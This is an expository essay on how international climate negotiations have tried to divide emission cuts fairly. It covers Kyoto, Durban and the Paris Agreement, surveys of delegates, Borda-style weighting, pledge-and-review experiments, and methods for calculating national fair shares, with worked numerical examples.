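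Müller's earlier study, *Justice in global warming negotiations* (1998), attributes this to a shared view that percentage cuts were fair as long as only developed countries had to make them. That is hard to reconcile with the 17 proposals, most of which came from developed countries that wanted something else. A flat rate may have been the easiest way to end the bargaining. Ringius and colleagues point out that some governments defended it because they feared that negotiations over unequal targets would never end.

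They also describe how negotiators usually combine fairness principles. Countries that are sufficiently alike accept equal obligations. Where the differences are larger, obligations follow responsibility or capability, and the poorest countries are exempt. Kyoto mostly used the two simplest parts of this scheme, with similar percentage cuts for most developed countries and no emission targets for developing countries. But negotiators have no agreed rule for how different two countries must be before their obligations should differ, so the boundary between the groups was open to dispute.

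Kyoto's division between Annex I and other countries soon looked arbitrary. Pickering, Vanderheiden and Miller (2012) observe in *If Equity's In, We're Out* that Singapore, Qatar and Saudi Arabia had higher incomes or emissions per person than many Annex I countries. Developing countries could volunteer to join the list, but they had little reason to, and few did. Most defended the division as a "firewall" against demands that they take on targets like those of rich countries. The United States, which rejected the protocol, held that any agreement had to include all major emitters.

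### Copenhagen and Durban

The Copenhagen Accord of 2009 lowered the firewall without replacing it with a formula. Developed and developing countries could both pledge to limit their emissions, although the accord called developed countries' pledges "commitments" and developing countries' pledges "actions". Each government decided what to offer. The pledges covered far more of the world's emissions than Kyoto had, and many developing countries' pledges were comparable to those of developed countries when measured against expected growth. Pickering and colleagues argue that this arrangement also made it easier for rich countries to offer less than their fair share. A year later in Cancún, the parties mentioned historical responsibility in a consensus decision for the first time, but they didn't say what should follow from it.

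In Durban in 2011, the parties had to set the terms for negotiating a new agreement, which they planned to conclude by 2015. In the final hours, senior negotiators huddled on the conference floor. Todd Stern, the chief US negotiator, reportedly told them, "If equity's in, we're out." Asked about it later, he said he might have used those exact words and that they certainly expressed the idea. The resulting decision, known as the Durban Platform, mentioned neither equity nor common but differentiated responsibilities, although both are core principles of the convention.

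Pickering and colleagues think wealthy states objected to what the word "equity" had come to mean in the talks. The convention links equity to the duty of developed countries to take the lead, and developing countries had long used this to argue that they should not have to accept equivalent commitments. Wealthy states feared that the word would bring back an exemption for China, India and other fast-growing emitters. Stern's explanation supports this reading. He said he had no objection to fairness for all parties, but that in a decision meant to put every major country in the same legal system, the word would "drive people back into the old paradigm".

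He was explaining himself to the press after winning the point, so his account is not conclusive evidence of his motives. Wealthy states also had reason to be wary because some formulas that counted historical emissions would have required the United States to cut its emissions to zero or below by 2050. Apart from the EU, developed countries generally resisted any approach based on fixed criteria and said that no single idea of fairness could fit their varied circumstances.

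Leaving the word out settled little legally, because the Durban Platform placed the new agreement "under the Convention", which arguably brought the convention's principles back in. But the omission let governments that disagreed about equity start negotiating without first resolving that disagreement.

Pickering and colleagues proposed a bargain to resolve the dispute. Developing countries would accept several categories of obligation in place of the firewall, with the richer and larger emitters among them taking on more. In return, developed countries would accept criteria for setting national targets. To make historical responsibility easier to accept, they suggested counting emissions only from about 1990, when the first major UN scientific assessment appeared, or accounting for earlier emissions through climate finance instead of emission rights.

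They also warned against expecting too much from formulas that had worked elsewhere. States share the cost of UN peacekeeping by formula, for example, but peacekeeping and the UN's regular budget together cost about $10 billion a year at the time. Estimates of the extra investment needed worldwide to cut emissions ran from $380 billion to $1.2 trillion a year by 2030. With so much more money at stake, states would have reason to fight at length over even a small change in a formula.

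### The Equity Reference Framework

In 2013 the African Group, which negotiates for African states, proposed the Equity Reference Framework, a looser approach than a formula. Countries would agree on indicators of fairness, such as past emissions, income and development needs. Each country would propose its own contribution, and the parties would compare the proposals with the indicators before making the contributions final. A government could still offer less than the indicators implied, but the other governments would be able to see the shortfall.

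The parties did not adopt the framework. At the COP in Warsaw that November, they invited each country to prepare its own contribution but did not agree on a common test of fairness. Both sides' positions in Durban probably explain why. Indicators of past emissions would have exposed rich countries to the criteria they had been resisting, while a single scale for everyone would have weakened the firewall that many developing countries were defending. The framework required less of countries than a formula did, but they would still have had to agree on what to measure and from what date.

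### What delegates chose in private

Official positions may make governments look further apart than their negotiators are. Kesternich, Löschel and Ziegler (2021), in *Negotiating weights for burden sharing rules in international climate negotiations*, tested this by asking delegates to combine rules instead of choosing between them. They contacted 5,840 people, most from the official participant lists for Cancún and Durban. 498 took part, and the analysis covers 329 respondents from 112 countries.

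Each delegate divided 100% among seven rules for sharing emission cuts, with an eighth option for a rule of their own. Two based shares on the emissions a country produces, one using current emissions and the other using average emissions since 1990. Two more used the same two periods but counted the emissions caused by what a country consumes, including imports. The remaining three were capability, equal per capita and grandfathering.

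Fewer than 3% of the delegates gave all their weight to one rule, and more than 80% gave some weight to at least half of the rules. The table shows the average weights in percent, with the two consumption rules added together and the delegates' own suggestions, which received 2.6% overall, left out.

| Delegates | Emissions since 1990 | Current emissions | Consumption | Capability | Equal per capita | Grandfathering |
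|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 19.3 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 14.0 | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| EU | 12.5 | 20.3 | 22.7 | 15.5 | 20.3 | 7.2 |
| Other, mostly developed | 11.9 | 15.3 | 23.0 | 15.5 | 19.1 | 10.8 |
| Brazil, South Africa, China | 21.2 | 14.0 | 27.5 | 15.2 | 9.2 | 8.4 |
| Small island states | 23.8 | 19.2 | 20.3 | 14.5 | 5.5 | 16.6 |
| Other developing | 24.7 | 19.8 | 21.7 | 11.7 | 9.5 | 9.7 |

Delegates from developing countries gave the equal per capita principle about half the weight that delegates from developed countries did, although it is supposed to be the poor countries' principle. Kesternich and colleagues suggest that developing countries gain less from it as their emissions per person rise, and that rules based on responsibility or capability can now give them more. The lack of Indian responses may also matter, because India stood to gain a great deal from the principle. The researchers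 found contact details for more than 60 members of India's delegation, but none of them took part.

Delegates disagreed least about capability. Its average weight ranged only from 11.7% to 15.5%, while the weight on emissions since 1990 ranged from 11.9% to 24.7%. More than a quarter of the delegates gave no weight to grandfathering or to equal per capita.

Some of this apparent flexibility probably came from the survey form, which had eight boxes and so encouraged delegates to fill in several. Four of the seven listed rules were versions of responsibility. Together these four received about 61% of the weight, but they would have received 57% if delegates had split their points evenly among the seven. The result is therefore weak evidence that delegates preferred responsibility to the other principles.

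The answers were also private and had no consequences, so a delegate who gave 15% to a rival's principle conceded nothing on behalf of a government. The 329 people in the analysis were under 6% of those contacted, and they may have been unusually interested in compromise. At best, the survey shows that many negotiators regard several principles as legitimate, not that they agree on how much each should count.

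### Self-interest and sincere disagreement

The weights partly follow the delegates' interests. Delegates from Brazil, South Africa and China gave less weight to current emissions than those from other developing countries, and the difference remained statistically significant after Kesternich and colleagues controlled for income, vulnerability to climate change and other factors. Delegates from developed countries gave emissions since 1990 about half as much weight as most developing countries' delegates did. Lange and colleagues found a similar pattern in their earlier survey.

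Self-interest doesn't explain everything, though. Lange and colleagues estimated that the EU would pay more under capability than under a rule based on current emissions, yet EU delegates gave capability more weight than most developing countries' delegates. Ringius and colleagues take a middle position that fits this evidence. They assume that governments act mainly from self-interest, but ideas of fairness limit what they can decently demand, guide them when their interests are unclear, and make them fight harder when they feel wronged.

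*Towards a Theory of Pure Procedural Climate Justice* (Brandstedt and Brülde, 2019) argues that countries would still fail to agree on shares even if every delegate were sincere. A well-informed and cooperative country might believe that capability is the right principle and still recognise that another country could reasonably choose historical responsibility. Neither would be bluffing or mistaken about the facts. If this is right, a mediator who exposes self-serving arguments may resolve some of the dispute but should not expect countries to then agree on a formula.

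### Blending the rules

When several principles seem legitimate, an obvious compromise is to average them. In the example of North, Middle and South, giving equal weight to past emissions, income and current emissions produces these shares of the cost of 100:

- North: (60 + 50 + 30) / 3 = 46.7
- Middle: (30 + 40 + 50) / 3 = 40
- South: (10 + 10 + 20) / 3 = 13.3

Each country pays less than under its worst rule, and all three principles affect the result. But North can ask why past emissions should count as much as current ones. Every 10 percentage points of weight moved from past to current emissions saves North 3 and costs Middle 2 and South 1. The countries are now arguing about weights instead of rules, and this argument is just as much about who pays.

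The new argument may still be easier to settle, because the range is smaller. If the countries agree that each rule deserves a weight of at least 25%, North's share must lie between 42.5 and 50, instead of between 30 and 60. The survey results also suggest that the gap may be small. If we take only the weights for emissions since 1990, capability and current emissions, and scale them up to 100%, then with these invented costs North would pay 45.6 under the average weights of the developed countries outside the EU and 47.3 under those of the "other developing" group.

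The three countries' weights would be unlikely to stay so close if they determined each country's share of the cost. If a negotiator averaged the weights they submitted, each country would do best to put all its weight on the rule that gave it the smallest share. Countries could also argue over which rules to include, since splitting responsibility into two rules, as the survey did, doubles its weight when all rules count equally. Countries would probably have the same incentives if an AI mediator collected their weights in confidence.

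### Müller's preference score

Müller's method derives the weights from votes. The parties first agree which proposals are justifiable. Each party then ranks them, giving 0 points to its least preferred proposal, 1 to the next and so on, a scoring system that Jean-Charles de Borda devised in the eighteenth century for elections to the French Academy of Sciences. Müller multiplies each party's points by the number of people it represents, then uses each proposal's total as its weight in an average of the proposals.

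In openDemocracy's *Where justice and realism meet*, Müller gives the example of a negotiation over emission permits between the United States and India, with populations rounded to 250 million and 1 billion. An equal per capita division would give India 80% of the permits, and grandfathering would give it 16%. If each country votes for the proposal that gives it more permits, equal per capita gets four times as many points as grandfathering. India's share is therefore 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 16, or about 67%, and the United States gets the other 33%. Applied to the whole world, the method would give a mix of about 75% equal per capita and 25% grandfathering.

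One attraction of the method is that it limits exaggeration. A country can't put all its weight on one rule, and because it has a fixed number of points to give, it does best by ranking the rules honestly from most to least favourable if it cares only about its own share. The rankings don't show what anyone thinks is fair, but Müller sees nothing wrong with countries voting for their own advantage as long as every proposal on the list is defensible.

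Weighting by population is harder to defend as neutral because it gives each person the same influence, which is close to the idea behind equal per capita emissions. If the United States and India had one vote each, the two proposals would count equally, and India's share would fall from 67% to 48%. The United States could reasonably say that the choice of voting rule had already settled much of the dispute.

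What each party pays also depends on which proposals are accepted for the vote. If North, Middle and South rank their three rules with one vote each, and South splits its points between the two rules that cost it the same, North pays 49.4. If North first persuades the others that past emissions are not a legitimate basis for sharing costs, it pays only 43.3 under the same method. Müller wrote his 2001 paper partly to warn against dismissing defensible proposals in this way. He argued that even grandfathering can rest on need, as when a poorly paid employee who can't afford to live near the office asks for a larger share of the company's driving permits. His method requires agreement on which claims are defensible before voting, and states have never used it to set their climate targets.

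## The Paris Agreement: each country sets its own pledge

The 2013 Warsaw conference settled the basic design of the Paris Agreement two years in advance by inviting each country to prepare its own contribution. Governments stopped trying to agree on how to divide the effort. Under the agreement's system, which diplomats call pledge and review, each country writes a nationally determined contribution (NDC), a pledge stating what it will do about its emissions, and the parties then review their progress together.

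The French hosts meant to avoid the old dispute. A 2016 essay by Oxford Climate Policy reports that one of the agreement's main architects described their strategy at a public event. The hosts' priorities had included "the need to get out of burden sharing and carbon budgets". A carbon budget is the total carbon dioxide the world can still emit while staying below a given temperature, so it raises the question of how much each country gets.

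### Binding procedures and voluntary targets

The agreement requires every party to submit a pledge, replace it every five years, give other governments the information they need to understand it, and report on progress. Each pledge is supposed to go further than the last. A party must also pursue domestic measures aimed at meeting its pledge, but the agreement does not require it to succeed.

This distinction almost caused trouble on the last day in Paris. In the final draft, developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission targets. The United States objected because a binding target would probably have needed Senate approval, which was very unlikely. The secretariat treated the word as a drafting error and read out a correction to "should", and the conference adopted the text.

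Every five years the parties also carry out a global stocktake, which compares their combined progress with the agreement's goals. The first ended in 2023, two years before the next pledges were due, so that governments could take its findings into account. The stocktake considers equity, but it does not grade individual countries. A compliance committee can take up the case of a country that fails to submit a pledge, but it cannot punish the country or decide whether a pledge is large enough.

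The agreement repeats the convention's wording on equity and on common but differentiated responsibilities, then adds "in the light of different national circumstances", a phrase from a 2014 joint announcement by the United States and China. Developed countries could take the addition to mean that a country's obligations should grow as it becomes richer, while developing countries could point out that the old principle was still there. The agreement still refers to developed and developing countries, but it dropped the convention's lists and doesn't say which countries are which.

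The phrase has lasted. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the COP31 talks in Antalya, uses it again without explaining it.

The table shows how the agreement, and the decision that governments adopted with it, handled the main disputed questions.

| Question | Outcome in Paris |
|---|---|
| How much warming is acceptable? | Settled: well below 2°C, with efforts to stay within 1.5°C |
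| Which countries must submit pledges? | Settled: all of them |
| How often must they renew them? | Settled: every five years |
| What must a pledge contain, and how will countries report on it? | Mostly postponed to a rulebook, adopted in Katowice in 2018 |
| How much money should developing countries receive after 2025? | Postponed |
| How much should each country cut? | Left to each country |
| Which equity principle should apply? | Left to each country, with a request to explain its choice |

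Governments may have less freedom over the size of their cuts than the table suggests. In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that countries have limited discretion over their pledges, which must be capable of contributing adequately to the temperature goal. The opinion is not directly binding, and the judges did not calculate any country's share.

Letting each government set its own pledge required concessions from both sides. Rich countries gave up negotiating China's target, and developing countries gave up the exemption they had defended since Kyoto. Carlarne (2019), in *Balancing Equity and Effectiveness*, accepts that the agreement offers no precise roadmap but considers it a more effective model of cooperation. Whether it is more effective depends on what countries pledge and then do, since almost any government can join a treaty that lets it choose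 its own obligations.

### Explaining why a pledge is fair

Before Paris, governments had agreed that a country could explain how its pledge was fair and ambitious given its national circumstances. The 2018 rulebook required countries to include this explanation with later pledges. This requirement is what remains of the search for a common standard, and it lets each government choose its own principle as long as it names one publicly.

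*Countries start to explain how their climate contributions are fair* (Winkler, Höhne and colleagues, 2017) examined 163 of the pledges that countries prepared for Paris. No indicator of equity appeared in all of them, and countries that cited the same indicator, such as emissions per person, presented it in very different ways. Of the 89% of pledges that discussed adapting to climate change, about two thirds used the country's vulnerability as part of their case for fairness.

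Most of the claims had no support or relied on analysis by the country's own experts, and only two pledges referred to independent evidence. None of the pledges addressed what would happen if every country applied the same approach. This omission matters most, because a country can easily satisfy a principle that it applies only to itself. If North, Middle and South each choose the row of the table that gives them the smallest share, their offers add up to 70 of the 100 they need.

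Winkler and colleagues suggested letting countries choose from a menu of quantified indicators. This would allow for different circumstances while limiting each government's freedom to invent its own test. It would also require countries to agree on what the menu includes, which had been one of the difficulties with the African Group's Equity Reference Framework.

Compliance with the formal requirement has since been good. IISD, summarising the UN's review of 48 pledges that 75 parties had submitted by the end of 2020, reports that almost all of them gave the required information. That count includes any country that filled in the sections, even if it wrote very little about fairness. The pledges have also become more complete. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) found that 89% of the parties it covered had economy-wide targets, up from 81% in their previous pledges. Complete targets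 make a country's effort easier to judge, although they don't supply a standard for judging it. Talks on improving the guidance for pledges stalled at COP31.

The legal analysis *Fairness, equity, and justice in the Paris Agreement* sets out an optimistic case for this system. The more openly countries explain their reasons, the easier it should become to narrow down which reasons are acceptable, and common criteria might emerge from practice over time. The analysis also finds that the agreement is not completely neutral between criteria, since capability is the most prominent, followed by vulnerability and then responsibility for emissions. That order suits the rich countries that resisted historical responsibility in Durban.

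Oxford Climate Policy expected the opposite. Its essay argues that judging fairness requires comparing countries, which the agreement avoids. A government that can't tell whether others are doing their part will assume they are doing the minimum and do the same, in a "race to the bottom". The essay proposed a pause between announcing a draft pledge and finalizing it, so that countries could compare their drafts and bargain over improvements. Once a target has passed through a government's cabinet and parliament, the government is unlikely to reopen it because of criticism from abroad.

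The essay also warned that a country that felt unfairly treated could leave. The United States has left twice under Donald Trump, who said in 2017 that the agreement was very unfair to his country. Few analysts of burden sharing would agree with him, given the country's high emissions and income. But the agreement contains no standard of fairness, so other governments could not point to one that the United States had accepted.

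### Participation and the remaining gap

Participation is the agreement's clearest success. Under Kyoto only the developed countries had emission targets. By September 2024, UNFCCC's *Nationally determined contributions under the Paris Agreement* could draw on pledges from all 195 parties. (There were 168 documents, because the EU's members submit one together.)

The latest round, which mostly sets targets for 2035, has been slower. The pledges were due in February 2025, but only 64 parties had submitted theirs by the end of that September. The number had reached 154 by August 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, a report on the newest UN synthesis. It had risen to 167 by 18 November, according to the draft from Antalya. Parties that have not submitted a pledge may face some embarrassment, but the agreement imposes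 no other penalty.

The 154 countries in the synthesis produce 71% of the world's emissions. If they carried out their plans, global emissions in 2035 would be 6% below the 2019 level, or 9% below if they also met their conditional targets, which usually depend on foreign support. Scientists say limiting warming to 1.5°C requires a cut of about 60%. A year earlier the UN had estimated a cut of 10%, but it had to model many pledges that countries had not yet submitted, and it still included the United States.

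The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) calculates the shortfall differently, using 2025 as the base year. The figures below come from the summary of its October 2026 report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The last row describes the most ambitious path still available, on which warming peaks at 1.7°C to 1.8°C and returns to about 1.5°C by 2100.

| Cut in global emissions from the 2025 level | By 2030 | By 2035 |
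|---|---|---|
| New pledges, if countries carry them out fully | 5–8% | 11–15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | 11% | 24% |
| Needed for the lowest possible overshoot of 1.5°C | 18% | 45% |

If countries met their pledges, including the conditional ones, emissions in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes above the most ambitious path and 6 billion above the path to 2°C. The larger gap is more than a quarter of the world's 2025 emissions. UNEP also concludes that the world can no longer keep warming within 1.5°C or only slightly above it.

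Projected warming has nevertheless fallen substantially. According to the Antalya draft, some projections before Paris showed an increase of more than 4°C, compared with about 2.6°C now if countries carry out their current plans. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) gives UNEP's projection for current policies as 2.8°C.

Most of that improvement is several years old. Climate Action Tracker, a group of researchers who assess governments' climate policies, finds in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) that progress has stalled for five years. It projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, up from the 2.6°C it projected from 2021 to 2024. Meeting the targets for 2030 and 2035 would lead to 2.6°C, the same as it projected a year earlier. The projection falls to about 2°C only if governments also keep their promises for the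 middle of the century, and many of those promises have no policies behind them yet.

### The agreement's effect and the effect of cheaper technology

The agreement accounts for at most part of the drop in projected warming from 4°C to 2.6°C. The higher figure comes from projections that assumed the world would keep building coal plants rapidly. Since 2015, solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, and fossil fuels have grown more slowly than analysts expected, as UNEP's summary notes. A government that replaces coal with solar because solar is cheaper would have had good reason to do so without a treaty.

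UNEP gives the agreement more credit. In its 2025 report, it argued that Paris had played a key role in lowering the projections and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). This is plausible because the price of technology depends partly on policy. German subsidies and Chinese factories had done much to make solar panels cheap before 2015, and a treaty joined by nearly every country may have persuaded investors that demand would keep growing. But by that reasoning, policies that came before the agreement also deserve much of the credit.

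The International Energy Agency's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* finds that the latest pledges don't require faster cuts than the previous round, as they should if the five-year cycle were driving countries to do more. The climate scientist Rogelj (2026) adds that the countries on course to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than their current trends. Such pledges require nothing beyond what was already going to happen. Many other countries have more demanding pledges, which they would need stronger policies to meet.

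The slower growth of emissions is equally hard to interpret. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8% a year after that, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The slowdown coincides with the agreement, but also with the spread of cheap renewables and the end of China's fastest industrial growth. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others, under the same procedural duties, increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

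UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimated that the American withdrawal would add about 0.1°C to the projections based on pledges, which gives a rough sense of scale. But this figure reflects only the removal of a pledge from the calculation, and a pledge that the next government abandons may never have reduced emissions much. On the available evidence, the agreement has probably contributed to lower emissions, but its share of the improvement is unknown and likely well below the total.

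### A laboratory test of review

Researchers can compare groups that negotiate under different rules, since they can't observe the last decade without the Paris Agreement. Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg did this in *An experimental investigation into 'pledge and review' in climate negotiations* (2016). Their volunteers played for real money in groups that needed contributions from their members to avoid a shared loss. Each group chose a collective target, and its members announced individual pledges before deciding how much to pay. Only some groups had a review process.

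Groups that expected a review chose higher targets and made larger pledges, but their contributions rose little, if at all. The review therefore widened the gap between what people pledged and what they contributed.

This result is easy to understand because a pledge costs the player nothing to make, and a large one earns approval. When the contribution is due, paying less saves money, and the player risks only disapproval from people they may never meet again.

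Governments face pressures that could make review more effective than it was in the laboratory. They meet the same counterparts every year, and a pledge can gain legal force at home if parliament writes it into law or a court relies on it. Companies may also base investments on it. But a government can set a target for 2035 and leave its successor to miss it, a temptation the volunteers did not have. The experiment is good evidence that review alone is a weak incentive, and the stalled projections since 2021 are consistent with that.

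### Negotiating one commitment for everyone

In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (2021), Klaus Schmidt and Axel Ockenfels tested a more basic feature of the Paris design, which is that each country chooses its own commitment. The economist Martin Weitzman had argued that countries would achieve more by negotiating a single number that applied to all of them, such as a minimum price on carbon.

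Suppose four countries each have 10 units of money, and every unit that one of them spends on cutting emissions brings a benefit of 0.4 to each of the four, including itself. The total benefit is 1.6, so the spending is worthwhile for the group. But the country that spends the unit gets back only 0.4, so it loses 0.6 whatever the others do. If each country cares only about its own interest, none will pledge anything, and all four will end up with the 10 units they started with.

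Now suppose that each country proposes one level of spending for everybody, and that the lowest proposal binds all four. A country that raises the common level by 1 still pays 1, but the other three pay 1 as well, and it receives 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. It gains 0.6. All four do best to propose the full 10, and each ends up with 16. In general, where *n* is the number of countries and *b* is the benefit of one unit to each of them:

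*gain from one more unit, separate pledges = b − 1*

*gain from one more unit, common commitment = n × b − 1*

The rule also removes the reason to bluff. Normally a country can make a low offer and benefit from the efforts of others, but under this rule a low offer reduces everyone's effort. Countries can also make high offers without being exploited, because none has to do more than the least willing country.

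In Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment, participants negotiated contributions to a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Like real countries, the participants differed in what cooperation cost them and how much they gained from it. Taking part was voluntary. The researchers compared three forms of negotiation: individual commitments, as in Paris; a package with a tailored figure for each party, as governments attempted at Kyoto; and one uniform commitment. The rules enforced the agreement in some treatments, while in others the participants had to sustain it themselves.

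The uniform commitment produced the most cooperation in both settings, even though a tailored package can, in principle, suit unequal parties better. A package requires agreement on many numbers, and every party has an interest in lowering its own, while a uniform commitment requires agreement on only one. The uniform commitment also gained the most from enforcement, which is a problem for climate policy because countries have repeatedly refused to accept enforcement.

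The finding seriously challenges the Paris Agreement, whose supporters defend self-chosen pledges as the only realistic way to include every country. On this evidence, including every country that way results in less effort. A country that offers more under Paris has no assurance that others will follow, whereas a common commitment makes each country's effort conditional on everyone else's.

But choosing one number for every country still raises the dispute about fairness, because negotiators have to decide what the number measures. An equal percentage cut amounts to grandfathering, and an equal limit on emissions per person is the equal per capita principle. In both cases, the negotiators would have chosen a principle from the table before bargaining over the level.

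A uniform carbon price is no more neutral. Suppose a price of $50 a tonne leads two countries to cut their emissions by a quarter, at an average cost of $25 a tonne. The rich country has an income of $60,000 per person and emits 8 tonnes per person. It cuts 2 tonnes per person for $50, or about 0.08% of income. The poor country has an income of $6,000 per person and emits 4 tonnes per person. It cuts 1 tonne per person for $25, or about 0.42% of income. The same price costs the poor country five times as much relative to its income, and it takes no account of past emissions. Brazil made a similar objection to the flat rate in 1997.

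Supporters of a common price can answer that money can correct the imbalance. Suppose one of the four countries in the example gains only 0.2 from each unit any of the four spends. A common increase of 1 would cost it 1 and return 0.8, so it would propose zero, and because the lowest proposal applies to everyone, the others would be held to zero too. The other three would each gain 0.6 from the increase. If each of them paid the reluctant country 0.1, it would come out 0.1 ahead, and they would still gain 0.5 each.

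The payments then need their own formula. The reluctant country could hold out for 0.5 from each of the others, and they could insist on giving it barely more than 0.2 in total. Whether a poor country should receive more than it needs to break even depends on the principles that Paris left to each government. The participants in the experiment also had no history of harming one another, and the researchers chose what the common commitment would measure.

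## Fair-share calculations without an agreed principle

The Paris Agreement lets each government decide what its fair share is, but anyone can compare its pledge with an independent estimate. Researchers produce these estimates with effort-sharing calculations, which divide a global emissions limit into national shares according to one or more equity principles. Advisory bodies use the results to recommend national targets, and judges have relied on them in climate lawsuits. Since states never agreed on a principle, researchers have to choose one or find a way to avoid choosing.

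### From a principle to a national share

The calculation starts with how much the world may still emit, which depends on how much warming is acceptable, how certain we want to be of staying below that level, and which emissions count. *National 'fair shares' in reducing greenhouse gas emissions within the principled framework* (Rajamani, Jeffery and colleagues, 2021) uses a 2030 total of 35 billion tonnes for a two-thirds chance of keeping warming below 1.8°C, and 25 billion for bringing it below 1.5°C by 2100. Allowing for aviation, shipping and land use leaves 31.9 and 23.4 billion tonnes to divide among countries.

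The researchers then need a start date and an indicator. One of the two methods in Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity*, gives every person an equal claim to emissions over a long period and subtracts what each country has already used:

*remaining budget = share of world population × (world emissions since the start date + world emissions still allowed) − country's own emissions since the start date*

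The date from which past emissions are counted can determine whether a country has exceeded its fair share. Suppose a country has 10% of the world's population, entitlements are proportional to population, and the world can still emit 400 units. If the count starts early, the world has emitted 600 units and the country 150. The country's entitlement is 10% of 1,000, or 100, so it is already 50 over. If the count starts later, the world has emitted 300 and the country 60. Its entitlement is then 10% of 700, or 70, so it has 10 left.

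The study gives results for 1950 and 1990. It also discounts past emissions by 1.5% a year, because older technology was less efficient. A tonne from 1990 therefore counts for about 63% of a tonne from 2021, and a tonne from 1950 for about a third. Brazil's 1997 proposal gave old emissions more weight, because they had been trapping heat for longer. There is a reasonable argument for each choice, but they change the result in opposite directions.

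An indicator based on capability would ignore past emissions. The second method in the same study allocates the world's remaining emissions in proportion to each country's population divided by its income per person. If two countries have equal populations and one has twice the income per person, it gets half the other's allowance.

Researchers who want to use several principles must also decide how to combine them. Many use a weighted blend, but choosing the weights is difficult. Robiou du Pont and colleagues instead apply each principle to a different part of the problem. Most pathways to 1.5°C require the world to remove carbon dioxide from the air as well as emit less of it. Their first method assigns removal to countries in proportion to their income and uses past emissions to determine how much each may still emit. The second uses income to determine how much each may emit and past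 emissions to assign removal. Neither method needs weights, but the United States, Russia and Qatar do better under the second, while the UK and Switzerland do worse.

The last step spreads each country's share over time. Most studies start every country at its current emissions and move it gradually to its fair level, since no country can transform its economy immediately. Researchers update these calculations every few years. For example, a country might emit 100 units, have a fair level of 20, and have 20 years to reach it in equal steps. If its emissions stay at 100, its allowance for 2030 depends on the year in which the calculation starts.

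| Start of the 20-year transition | Allowance for 2030 |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 40 |
| 2020 | 60 |
| 2025 | 80 |
| No transition | 20 |

A pledge to emit 80 units in 2030 is twice the fair level by the first calculation and exactly fair by the third, although the country has not changed its pledge or cut its emissions. Robiou du Pont and colleagues call this a grandfathering effect that rewards inaction. They ranked G20 countries by how far their pledges exceed their fair shares. When they added a 20-year transition to their second method, Canada and Australia each dropped nine places in the ranking, and the United States and South Korea each dropped eight.

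Their remedy is to start every country at its fair level immediately. The allowances of the United States, Canada and Australia then fall below zero before 2035, even if responsibility is counted only from 1990. No country could achieve this at home, so the shares make sense only if countries can meet them partly by paying for cuts elsewhere. The remedy also makes the results more extreme, because most pledges are then either in line with 1.5°C or too weak even for 4°C. A government could therefore improve its pledge substantially without improving its rating. Some very poor countries, such as Ethiopia, receive allowances far above their current emissions. If they could sell the surplus, climate policy would become a way of reducing poverty, which some people would welcome and others would consider a separate question.

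### The case of China

China's first pledge under the Paris Agreement shows how much these settings matter. In 2017, researchers using the Climate Equity Reference Calculator found that the pledge was nearly in line with 1.5°C. A year later, Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen (2018), in *Warming assessment of the bottom-up Paris Agreement emissions pledges*, rated it at over 5.1°C, the top of their scale. On that rating, the world would warm by more than 5.1°C by 2100 if every other country set a target as weak as China's relative to its own fair share. To meet their calculated fair share for a 2°C pathway, China would have had to lower its 2030 emissions target by an additional amount equal to 89% of its 2010 emissions. Under the 2017 calculation, China had to do very little more, even to meet the stricter 1.5°C goal.

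Much of the difference probably comes from what the two models divide. The calculator starts from a forecast of each country's emissions without climate policy, then divides the required cuts from those forecasts among countries. A fast-growing economy has a high forecast, so it can make a large cut and still emit a lot. The 2018 study divides the remaining emissions directly, so expected growth does not increase a country's allowance in the same way.

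A poor country can reasonably argue that its share should allow for the growth it still needs, though critics can reasonably object to giving it credit for avoiding emissions that existed only in a forecast. But the calculator's result has less support. Robiou du Pont and colleagues point out that most other assessments, including some by Chinese institutions, found the pledge much weaker than the calculator did.

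### Letting each country choose its principle

Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen wanted a standard that did not require agreement about fairness. Their method lets each country use the principle that suits it best, then tightens the shared goal until total emissions are low enough.

The researchers first choose a pathway for global emissions, such as one that keeps warming well below 2°C. They calculate each country's allowance under every principle on a list and give it the largest. These allowances add up to more than the pathway permits, so the researchers replace the pathway with a stricter one and recalculate, repeating this until the total fits:

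*next goal = current goal − (sum of chosen allowances − original limit) / 2*

Suppose the limit is 100 units, and the allowances countries choose always add up to 1.2 times the goal. With a starting goal of 100, the first total is 120, so the goal falls to 90. The second total is 108, so the goal falls to 86. It settles at about 83, where the allowances add up to 100. Every country has used its favourite principle but applied it to a smaller amount.

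The researchers began with five approaches. Grandfathering was the most generous for 47 countries, equal emissions per person over time for 44, a formula that protects a right to develop for 41, capability for 35, and a simple version of equal per capita for only 5. Under a 2°C pathway, the sum of each country's most generous allocation for 2030 was close to the total of the countries' actual pledges. Governments were collectively offering about what we would expect if each had picked the principle most generous to it. The match may be a coincidence, since many pledges were weaker or stronger than the model's figure for that country.

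If countries continued to choose in this way, the world would warm by about 2.3°C by 2100. To stay well below 2°C without agreeing on a principle, they would all have to calculate their shares as if the goal were 1.3°C. To limit warming to 1.5°C, they would have to use 1.1°C.

The same idea works for dividing a bill. If each country picks the principle under which it pays least, North, Middle and South offer 30, 30 and 10. These offers total 70, which is 30 short of the cost, so each has to rise by the same proportion.

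Now North asks to add another principle to the list, an equal charge for every person. If 10% of the three countries' people live in North, 40% in Middle and 50% in South, each country would pay the same percentage of the bill. North can argue that everyone benefits from a stable climate and should pay the same for it.

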